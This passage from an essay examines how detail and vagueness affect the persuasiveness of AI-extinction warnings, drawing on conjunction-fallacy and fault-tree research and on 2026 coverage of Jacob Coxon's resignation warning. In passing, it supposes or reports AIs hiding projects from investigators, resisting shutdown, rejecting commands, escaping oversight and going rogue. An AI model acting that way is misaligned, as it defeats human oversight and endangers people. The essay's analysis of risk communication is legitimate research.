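Someone who wants to persuade sceptics could start with the obstacles that many of the paths share. An eleventh path that needs the same robots as the other ten adds almost nothing, but a demonstration that AIs can keep a power station and a data centre running for a year without people would make many paths more plausible at once. So would tests in which an AI hides a large project from investigators who know they are looking for one. People can measure both abilities long before a catastrophe.

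Believers could also try to make a prediction like the one about the magnetic stripes. They might say in advance which kind of training will make an AI resist being switched off and which change will stop it, then let sceptics run the experiment. Success would show that they understand what such AIs want. It wouldn't show that an AI could kill everyone, so they would still need at least one path whose middle steps a hostile expert had examined, privately if necessary, and failed to refute.

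Sceptics have spent much of their effort refuting single scenarios, and a believer can dismiss each refutation. They would do better to find an obstacle that every scenario faces and that extra intelligence doesn't remove. Kaveh is looking for one when he writes about hauling material around the globe. If he could show that no AI could replace the people who maintain its machines without decades of visible construction, he would have answered the plague, drone and nanobot scenarios together, at least for any AI that aimed to outlive us.

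Sceptics could also measure d. Before an AI starts work on a practical problem, such as making a new material or a cheaper battery, a panel of experts could list every approach they think might succeed. If the AI's eventual solution were on the list nine times out of ten, human searches would deserve far more weight than believers give them. If it were there only three times out of ten, sceptics would have to stop treating the lack of a convincing path as strong evidence. Believers would rightly object that d would be lower for a superintelligence than for today's AIs, but repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show how fast d was falling.

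## Whether detail makes a catastrophe more believable

Hearing how a disaster would happen can change how likely people think it is, whether or not the account is sound. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about wars, floods, diseases and cars that won't start.

### When a cause is added

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland.

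The forecasters who considered both events gave an average of 0.47 percent, and those who considered only the suspension gave 0.14 percent. These averages are inconsistent. Any future in which Russia invades Poland and relations break down is also a future in which relations break down, so the pair of events can't be more likely than the breakdown alone. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

for any two events A and B. Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy.

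Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other forecasts, including one that they put to 245 students in Canada. (The figures are geometric means, which a few very high guesses distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
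| US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The added cause seems to matter more than the added words. In another of their experiments, 58 percent of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a second, unrelated man, only 29 percent of a new group made the same error. The sentence was just as long, but one man's age can't explain another man's heart attack.

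Adding a motive can also make a crime seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a Mr P., a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank the possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. Half the students saw a list that included "killed one of his employees", while the list for the other half added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Of the students given no motive, 23 percent thought the killing was more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 50 percent of those given the motive.

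Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several problems like this that a cause or motive tends to make an event seem more likely if it explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely itself, and isn't something people would have thought of anyway. The usual examples of how AI would kill everyone each fall short on one of these conditions. Most listeners find an engineered disease fairly believable, but it is usually the first thing they think of. Diamondoid bacteria wouldn't occur to most listeners, but few find them likely.

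### Whether the forecasters made a mistake

Some critics think participants in such experiments misunderstand the question. But the forecasters can't have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because the group who considered the suspension alone never saw the other version. Students also made the error with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 of them $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the front, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. Yet 65 percent bet on the longer one, presumably because it had more green.

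Wording affects how often people make this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. In the original version, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for the second question. That fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25 percent when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes. Kahneman later tested the effect of wording with Ralph Hertwig, one of his critics, and Barbara Mellers, who acted as arbiter. Their experiments, published in 2001, still found the error in some problems that asked about numbers of people, and Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about how to interpret it.

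A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters who read about Poland learned of a plausible way for relations to break down, which the others may not have thought of. In that case the others failed to imagine it, and 0.14 percent was too low. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment can't show which was closer to the truth.

The same doubt applies to anyone who becomes more worried after reading *AI 2027*. Suppose a reader puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 2 percent, then reads the scenario and puts the chance of those particular events at 5 percent. She has to change one of these estimates, because the scenario is only one way AI could kill everyone and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Raising the 2 percent may be reasonable if she had never considered that people might hand their factories over to an AI they trusted. If she was only impressed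 by how well the events fitted together, she should lower the 5 percent.

Yudkowsky knew about this problem long before he helped write the story of Sable. In his early essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he warns that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. In another, *Burdensome Details*, he worries about futurists who produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". Someone who shares this worry has a respectable reason not to tell a story about extinction, even a good and harmless one, because it might persuade people more than it should.

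### How a story can mislead in both directions

Each event in a scenario can seem likely even when the whole sequence isn't. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all eight happen is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. Adding a ninth step can't raise that figure, but it may make the story more coherent. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who guesses at a motive to fill a gap in a case. They also quote Pooh-Bah, from the comic opera *The Mikado*, who says he added false details to lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

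They point out that people who judge by scenarios also tend to underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working. The whole plan has a 48 percent chance of working (0.9^7) and a 52 percent chance of failing. Most people would find it easier to picture the plan working, because that happens in only one way, while it could fail at any of seven points.

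Some people who warn of extinction think that AI has many possible routes to killing everyone, none of them especially likely. They can expect listeners to underrate the danger if they state it generally, but listeners may overrate a single route if it is told as a story. The story may make a listener's estimate of the overall danger more accurate while giving her a false idea of how it would probably happen. A speaker could correct this by saying that the story is unlikely and the total risk is higher, but that is hard to get across in an interview.

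People who expect humanity to come through safely face the same problem. A story in which companies notice a misbehaving AI, fix it and carry on also has several steps, and readers may think it more likely than it is.

### Lists of ways things can go wrong

Speakers who don't want to rely on one story can list several paths instead. The best-known experiment on such lists used a fault tree, an engineering chart that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The failure in this case was a car that wouldn't start.

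*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes showing the chart to three groups of students. One group of 93 saw six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw charts with three of the six main branches missing. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The researchers calculated how much should have gone there from the answers of people who saw the full chart. They later repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

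| Who saw a shortened chart | Missing branches | Share put under "all other problems" | Share that belonged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

Slovic and colleagues summed this up by saying that what was "out of sight" was also "out of mind". They thought the mechanics did almost as badly as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics adjusted about half as much as they should have and the students who saw the same chart less than a third. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

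In a second study, people who saw a shortened chart gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start, which is the result that matters most for the "how" question. If people judge AI in the same way, someone who hears two routes to extinction will estimate a lower total risk than someone who hears six, even if both know that the list is incomplete. A sceptic who has read RAND's study of three routes may likewise give too little weight to the routes it didn't cover.

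*Fault Trees* (1978; reprinted in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) separates the number of causes from the amount of detail about them. Adding detail to a chart of possible causes had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. On this evidence, someone who wants AI to seem more dangerous would do better to divide "engineered disease" into two kinds than to describe one kind at greater length, though neither change would make the danger any greater.

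*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect what a chart leaves out. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure what "all other problems" covers, or they may trust whoever drew the chart to have included everything important. Trust would matter a great deal with AI, because a listener who hears a well-known researcher mention only nanotechnology may reasonably suppose that this was the researcher's best example.

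### When a longer list backfires

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general theory around results like these. They use "unpacking" to mean replacing a broad description with a list of the things it covers. For instance, "she will travel to Europe" could become "she will travel to France, to Italy or to somewhere else in Europe". Both descriptions cover the same event, but people tend to judge it more probable when the description is unpacked.

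Unpacking the alternative makes the original event seem less probable. Someone warning about AI can therefore make extinction seem more likely by unpacking it into disease, starvation, heat and attack by machines, and a sceptic can do the same for survival by unpacking it into a ban, a technical dead end, friendly AIs and successful policing. Either list may sway an audience even if it tells them nothing new. An interviewer who asks only "How would it kill us?" helps the person warning of extinction, if that person has several answers ready.

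Listing examples can also make a warning less believable. In a 2004 paper on typical and atypical unpacking, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming unusual members of a category, followed by "or any other", could make people judge the whole category less probable. People seem to think mainly of the examples they are given. So if someone answers the "how" question with "nanobots, or something else", listeners may judge the whole claim by how plausible they find nanobots.

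Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found a related mistake. "A or B" must be at least as likely as A, yet in their two studies people very often judged it less likely than one of the two events. Participants seemed to average the two likelihoods, and the error didn't come from reading "or" as "one but not both". If a listener gives engineered disease a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and nanobots a 1 percent chance, the chance that one or the other does so is at least 10 percent. Someone who averages will say about 5.5 percent, so mentioning nanobots nearly halves the apparent danger.

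These findings partly conflict, and no single one is enough to base a campaign on. Together they suggest that a speaker would be more convincing with a few separate paths, each of which the audience already finds fairly believable, than with a long list that includes some strange ones. This is a problem for a speaker who worries about information hazards, because the strange paths are usually the ones that are safe to describe.

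### What people can and can't picture

Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students in an experiment imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that students became more confident of the result they had imagined, even though they knew that the exercise was hypothetical and that the researchers had no inside information about the election.

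Imagining can also affect what people do. In a 1982 study, homeowners who imagined themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when someone later offered it to them. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, first published in 1985) explains this result by availability, meaning that people judge an event as more likely when they can easily picture it or recall examples of it.

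They then asked what would happen if the event was hard to picture. Participants read about a disease and judged how likely they were to catch it. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while others read about vague or internal ones, such as an inflamed liver. Some participants only read the description, and others also tried to imagine having the disease. Imagining the easy symptoms made the disease seem more likely. But people who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to catch the disease than people who had only read about them.

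This is the most worrying result in the research for someone who offers a remote example. If a speaker asks an audience to picture Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria and most of them can't, they may end up less worried than if the speaker had given no example. Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can predict a superintelligence's path may have the same effect, because he asks people to accept that something will happen without being able to picture how. He could answer, correctly, that being unable to picture it is no reason to think it less likely.

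However, Sherman and colleagues asked about an illness, and everybody has been ill, whereas nobody has experienced human extinction. A person who can't picture extinction may not react the way a student does to an unfamiliar symptom.

Such effects can last. *Risks real and imagined* (2021) is a commentary on a study from the Covid-19 pandemic in which adults imagined a scenario tailored to their own lives. One to three weeks later, those aged 60 to 81 saw more risk in everyday activities than people of the same age in the control groups. The commentary calls this surprising because older adults usually have more trouble imagining future events. But the virus was already spreading around the participants, and the researchers could compare perceived risk with local case numbers, which is not possible for extinction.

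The news affects which dangers people easily recall. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, though diabetes killed about twice as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had a similar bias, publishing about three times as many articles about homicide as about all deaths from disease. The researchers cautioned that newspapers might be following their readers' interests instead of shaping them.

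They conclude that merely discussing an unlikely danger may make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. This should bother anyone who talks about AI risk in public. Their example is the biologists who publicly raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, in the 1970s. People praised the biologists at first. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the biologists came under attack. Many soon regretted having said anything.

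### Stories and statistics

A p(doom) is a statistic and *AI 2027* is a story. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Simon Zebregs and colleagues pooled the results of experiments that compared how well statistical evidence and narratives persuade people. Statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more effect on what people intended to do.

That makes the popular advice to "tell a story" look too simple, though the comparison doesn't fit the AI debate well. A typical statistic in such an experiment reports how often something has happened, such as how many people a disease killed last year. A p(doom) isn't based on a record like that, so listeners have no obvious reason to trust it as much. A narrative can also be vague about how the catastrophe happens. For example, a moving story about the last family on Earth might never explain what killed everyone else.

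### Experiments with AI risk itself

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems AI already causes, such as bias. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the immediate harms. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

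This is good evidence that a headline about catastrophe can raise concern even though it has no room to explain a mechanism. But Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk people read about, not how specifically the headlines explained it, so a headline that named a weapon might have raised more concern or less.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which criticised RAND's study, has surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI risk. It asked them to name the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and more of them named AI afterwards. The articles and videos differed in length, speaker, tone, argument and how much they explained, so the surveys can't show which of these made the difference. People who answer the same question twice in one sitting may also guess what the researchers hope to find.

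AI Impacts summarised ten arguments that AI is an existential risk and polled readers on how compelling they found each one. Some of the arguments are fairly concrete, such as that AI will give people new tools for mass destruction, and others are more abstract, such as that humans would be in the position of a less capable species. The poll can't show whether being concrete makes an argument more compelling, because the arguments also differ in who or what causes the disaster. People who choose to read AI Impacts may also be unlike the general public.

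All three asked useful questions, but none of them changed the mechanism while keeping the rest of the message the same.

### A test of the answers to the "how" question

An experiment could do this by having one speaker record four versions of the same short interview. In each, the speaker gives the same argument that a misaligned AI could kill everyone, and the interviewer then asks how it would happen.

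| Version | The speaker's answer |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | A superintelligence would find some way, and nobody can predict which |
| Refusal | There are ways, but describing them could help someone use them |
| Remote example | Self-copying machines far beyond present technology |
| Familiar example | An engineered disease, described no more closely than a newspaper would |

All four answers should be the same length. The researchers could lengthen the vaguer ones with something neutral, such as an account of how the speaker came to work on the subject. If they added more about the AI's motives instead, the extra argument might cause a difference between the groups. They would also need two or three examples of each kind. With only one, the disease might do better than the machines because people remember Covid, not because they prefer familiar examples in general.

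Each participant would hear one version and then answer questions about three things:

- **Belief:** how likely is it that AI will kill everyone this century?
- **Trust:** how honest and how well informed is the speaker?
- **Policy:** would the participant support particular measures, such as safety tests before release or a halt to the most advanced AI?

Researchers should measure the speaker's credibility, belief in extinction and support for limits on AI separately, because the same answer could raise one and lower another. Refusing to give a specific answer might make the speaker seem responsible without making extinction seem any likelier. A familiar example, such as a pandemic, might raise belief but lead people to support better pandemic defences rather than limits on AI.

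Researchers should ask some of the people who heard an example how likely AI is to kill everyone in that particular way, and ask others how likely AI is to kill everyone by any means. If the first group gave higher figures on average, they would be making the same error as the forecasters in Istanbul, and the researchers would know that at least part of the example's effect was unjustified.

Asking people about their beliefs before the interview would show how much each person's beliefs changed, but the question might influence them. For this reason, *Imagination and Message Framing*, a study of health messages with 57 older adults and 118 students, gave only half of its participants a test beforehand. An experiment on AI could do the same and compare the two halves.

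It would need far more people than that. Suppose 30 percent of those who heard no mechanism supported a halt. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 35 percent with another version, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 5,600 for all four. To detect a rise to 40 percent, they would need only about 360 in each. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than either design requires, so recruiting enough people should be feasible.

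The older experiments suggest that the familiar example should raise belief more than the unexplained warning does, and that the remote one might lower it if people can't picture the machines. The effect of the refusal is harder to predict, because none of those experiments included a speaker who claimed to know the cause but wouldn't name it. A refusal is very weak evidence, so a large change in belief in either direction would show that people were reacting to something else, perhaps to how the refusal sounded.

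The researchers should question everyone again a few weeks later, since the effect of a vivid example may fade. They could also ask what participants remember of the interview. Someone who remembers the disease but has forgotten that AI was supposed to cause it hasn't really taken in the warning.

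## Whether vagueness has cost the warning public support

The most widely seen warning of 2026 didn't explain how AI would kill anyone. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out.

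Two more Anthropic researchers went public that night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment research. He said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

By the following evening the post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). A day later it had passed 150 million. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces it on 15 September with 169 million views and 791,000 likes. Nearly 90% of those views came in the first two days, before most critics had published anything.

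So a warning can reach an enormous audience without explaining how AI would kill everyone, but it is much harder to tell whether this one persuaded its readers. X's view count can include several views by the same person, and it includes readers who didn't believe the post as well as those it alarmed. The post got about one like for every 214 views, and some of the people who liked it may only have admired Coxon for quitting.

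### What Coxon said when people asked how

Coxon gave several interviews over the next few days. He told CNN that today's AI was no threat to civilisation, but that he was frightened by how fast it was improving itself. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) adds that he had at first meant only to quit, then decided his resignation might do some good if people shared it. On TMZ's programme, he gave a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years if AI companies didn't get things in check.

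CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* quotes Coxon as saying that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator* or other science fiction films. In another television interview, excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he insisted that his former colleagues were sincere. He said they raced because they didn't trust their competitors to be careful, and would love an international body to let them go at a reasonable pace.

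These answers cover how soon the danger might come, how likely it is and whether insiders believe in it. The film comparison comes closest to describing how AI would kill people, and it probably did not help him with anyone who already thought the warning was science fiction.

Coxon acknowledged on X that he needed to "work on" explaining how exactly AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." The Associated Press reported this on 23 September in a story that ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (2026).

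Coxon's phrase "difficult to convey" doesn't quite match any of the usual answers. Yudkowsky says nobody can know the path, and some biosecurity specialists say they know of paths but won't describe them. Coxon might have meant either of these, or simply that a believable scenario is too long for a post on X. He can't have meant that nobody had written one, because *AI 2027* and the story of Sable had both been out for about a year or more. A listener would learn very little from his reply about whether he had a particular scenario in mind.

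Coxon's response to Scott Galloway had a similar weakness. Galloway had accused people who sound the alarm about AI of catastrophising and "techno-narcissism". TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) reports that Coxon called that fair, but said everyone would start to notice as AI affected more of their daily lives. People may well notice, but they could lose their jobs to AI and still not know how it would kill them.

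### How journalists filled the gap

Reporters had to explain the danger to their audiences, so they found mechanisms elsewhere. On 9 September the PBS host Geoff Bennett interviewed Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had spoken to Coxon the day before. Bennett suggested that people were worried about a theoretical chain of events involving a far more capable system, not a chatbot that was out to kill people. Ramkumar agreed and said that AI systems would start training themselves and learn to reject human commands. Once they could direct drone swarms or robots, he said, they might decide that they didn't need humans to meet their objectives.

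That is a clearer answer than Coxon's, though it still leaves out the steps between drones and everyone's death. Ramkumar also stressed that people who describe such scenarios attach probabilities to them and don't necessarily think them likely.

The Buffalo radio station WBEN asked Arun Vishwanath, a cybersecurity expert, "But how?" He said people were afraid of a model that could hack into vital systems on its own, not of Terminator-type robots. A listener who had also seen the CBS interview could fairly wonder whether *Terminator* was the right comparison. At Scripps News, the headline of Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, promised the explanation that Coxon had found so difficult to give.

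The Associated Press put together the fullest list, taking most of its detail from the RAND study.

| Who answered | What would happen | Who would be acting |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | New weapons, attacks on infrastructure or a seizure of power | People or AI |
| Ramkumar, on PBS News Hour | AI rejects commands and directs drones or robots | AI |
| Vishwanath, on WBEN | AI hacks into vital systems | AI |
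| Associated Press, in ABC News | Nuclear war, engineered disease or AI escaping oversight | Mostly people |

The last column matters because Coxon had warned about companies racing to build an AI that improves itself. The Associated Press reported that many researchers see the danger as people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. It also noted that in RAND's account of an engineered disease, humans would oversee and carry out the attack. Readers who took this as the explanation of Coxon's post might reasonably conclude that governments should keep AI away from terrorists, but he had described a different danger.

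When someone warns of extinction without saying how it would happen, people hear whichever explanation a reporter or expert supplies. That explanation may support a different policy from the one the speaker wanted.

### What the critics objected to

Many commentators called the warning vague or unconvincing, but they had quite different faults in mind.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, attacked the scenarios themselves, telling the Associated Press that the arguments "just don't really hold water", that they were "sci-fi", and that they appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thought AI companies found them useful for recruiting. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he can't easily be dismissed as an outsider. A specific mechanism might have changed his mind if he had found each step plausible, but a poor one would have given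 him more to ridicule.

Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) that Coxon offered no proof and nothing specific that the public or regulators could act on. She used the word "vague" about this, rather than about how AI would kill everyone. Coxon hadn't pointed to a project that somebody could shut down, published emails showing executives ignoring a warning, named a leader who ought to resign or suggested a law. Forlini quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". One of Forlini's friends, an arts reporter, had asked her what to do about the impending AI apocalypse, and Forlini thought everyone should be asking that.

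Nothing on Forlini's list is an account of how people would die. Even if Coxon had described an engineered plague from start to finish, Forlini would still have wanted the emails. Without mentioning plagues, he could have satisfied her completely by showing that managers had overruled a safety team in a particular week.

Coxon had said more in public about what to do than the post suggested. According to *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026), he had floated a temporary ban on improving what AI models can do. Ramkumar said that Coxon and others who shared his view wanted the United States, China and other leading economies to agree on a coordinated slowdown if AI became too powerful. Ramkumar called such an agreement a long shot. Both requests are specific, but most people who saw the post probably never heard them.

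Other critics asked why anyone should take Coxon's word for it. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied on X that he was surprised by "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, also cited reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most, and described a billionaire campaign to profit from the public's panic. The headline on an Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) wrongly gave him three years at the company. He had spent most of those years at OpenAI, so Bremmer's remark understates his experience, but all of it was in training models, which gave him no special knowledge of epidemics, power grids or war.

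Ball generalizes this complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He finds it odd that a junior researcher caused such a frenzy by repeating claims that Bostrom and others had made for years. He thinks journalists barely examined where the claims came from because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the AI industry has trained the public to react like this, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

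Of these criticisms, Ball's depends most on the lack of a stated mechanism, although he doesn't put it that way. Without any steps to check, the audience can judge little except the speaker. Bremmer and Tenbarge were bound to ask how long Coxon had been in the job, because he had offered few other claims to examine.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever executives really believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because people of all political views were turning against data centres and some schools had banned AI from classrooms. A specific account of how AI would kill everyone would not answer this objection, and a more gripping one might make the distraction worse.

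Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are some evidence against Lennard, since their headlines about catastrophe didn't make people care less about immediate harms. But the experiments measured what the public worried about, and Lennard was mostly writing about executives. A chief executive who spends an interview talking about the end of the world can avoid discussing waste water from data centres.

Only Guerrero-Saade's complaint was mainly about whether the physical story made sense. The others were about evidence of wrongdoing, advice, authority and priorities. Vagueness made the warning easier for most of these critics to attack, but a precise account of how people would die would have satisfied few of them.

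### Why a warning without a mechanism travelled so far

Ramkumar's first explanation was that Coxon was leaving. People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise money or shape regulation in their own favour can easily dismiss an employee's warning. The computer scientist Cal Newport had made that argument in June in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), accusing AI leaders of "doom trolling". The argument is weaker against somebody who has quit. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

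That's good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people often give up money for mistaken beliefs.

Leaving an AI company can't fully explain the attention Coxon's warning received, because others had left before him. Hinton, who is far more eminent, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. A leading safety researcher resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, which ABC News covered in *Top AI researcher warns 'world is in peril'* (2026). Forlini nevertheless thought Coxon's might be the first AI warning to truly break into the mainstream. By then even the singer Sheryl Crow was urging her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

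Hubinger's reply probably made a difference. As Ramkumar pointed out, Anthropic's staff could have distanced themselves from Coxon. Instead, Hubinger, a senior scientist who still worked there, agreed with him. Hubinger already shared the belief, though, and he confirmed only that people at Anthropic really hold it, without vouching for any particular way AI would kill everyone.

The other likely explanation is the summer's news about AI agents escaping their makers' control. PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) shows that people were already demanding new rules by 31 August, eight days before Coxon's post. Forlini thought these incidents gave the public a concrete example of an AI going rogue, and that worries about jobs and data centres had also made people more willing to listen. Ball suggests that the post may have been the final straw for an already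 uneasy public.

If that's right, Coxon didn't have to explain how an AI might get out of control because his readers had just seen it happen on the news. They had evidence for an early step towards extinction, even though nobody had told them about the later ones. The same post might have done much worse in 2023.

If anger about data centres helped people take an extinction warning seriously, then present and distant harms weren't simply competing for attention, which is awkward for Lennard.

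Vagueness may have helped the post to spread. Pinker could mock *AI 2027* by quoting its drones, but Coxon's post offered no such detail to quote. A short warning that lets readers imagine the danger for themselves may also suit people who disagree about the details, as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement did. This is only a guess, because nobody has compared Coxon's post with a version that described a specific danger, such as a plague.

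### What politicians and the public did next

Within a week Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune. Ramkumar noticed calls for regulation from left and right, and thought the Trump administration had become a little more willing to look at models before release, though only voluntarily. He also saw hardly any agreement about what the rules should be, even within each party in Congress.

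By early December, Transformer was discussing three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models, but none has become law. Members of Congress evidently didn't need a specific account of how AI would kill everyone to draft a bill. Officials running the evaluations would need something closer to one, because they would have to decide which abilities to test for and what level of each is too dangerous.

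Coxon can't take credit for all of this, because a senator who decided to act in September had several reasons besides his post on X. Anthropic had called for a global pause by 4 June, when CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2026) covered the story. OpenAI's head of research, Jakob Pachocki, published his own concerns for humanity in the same week as Coxon's post. On 17 September, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models.

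Polls don't settle the matter either. In October, AP-NORC found most American adults think AI is developing too fast. That puts a majority behind the general direction Coxon wanted, but people can hold that opinion because of their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's homework, without believing AI will kill anybody.

The poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 asked a different question, whether AI threatens humanity's future, so the difference between the two results would not show a change in opinion. To measure one, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question before and after 8 September.

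Even a matched pair of polls would not show whether vagueness reduced public support for the warning. Suppose that belief in a serious risk of extinction rose from 30 percent in August to 40 percent in October. The rise could be due to Coxon, Hubinger, the runaway agents, the executives or the explanations that journalists supplied. Vagueness reduced support if a believable mechanism would have raised the October figure to 50 percent, but it helped if a mechanism would have sounded like a film plot and held the figure at 35. The polls would look the same in both cases, because nobody saw the same warning from the same man with a mechanism attached.

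Coxon's post is also a poor basis for generalizing, since people discuss it because it spread, and plenty of other vague warnings presumably went unnoticed. The post's success shows that a warning can spread without giving a mechanism, but not how often leaving one out makes a warning fail.

### MIRI's November campaign

In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, and planned to show its video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertising in New York. MIRI's chief executive said the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and should be able to see what they were being signed up for.

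In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, was glad that MIRI was spending money on an advertisement but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. The advertisement says that superintelligence threatens everything we love but doesn't explain why. It also never defines superintelligence, and rcc guessed that many viewers would confuse the term with President Trump's rebranding of AI as "Super Intelligence".

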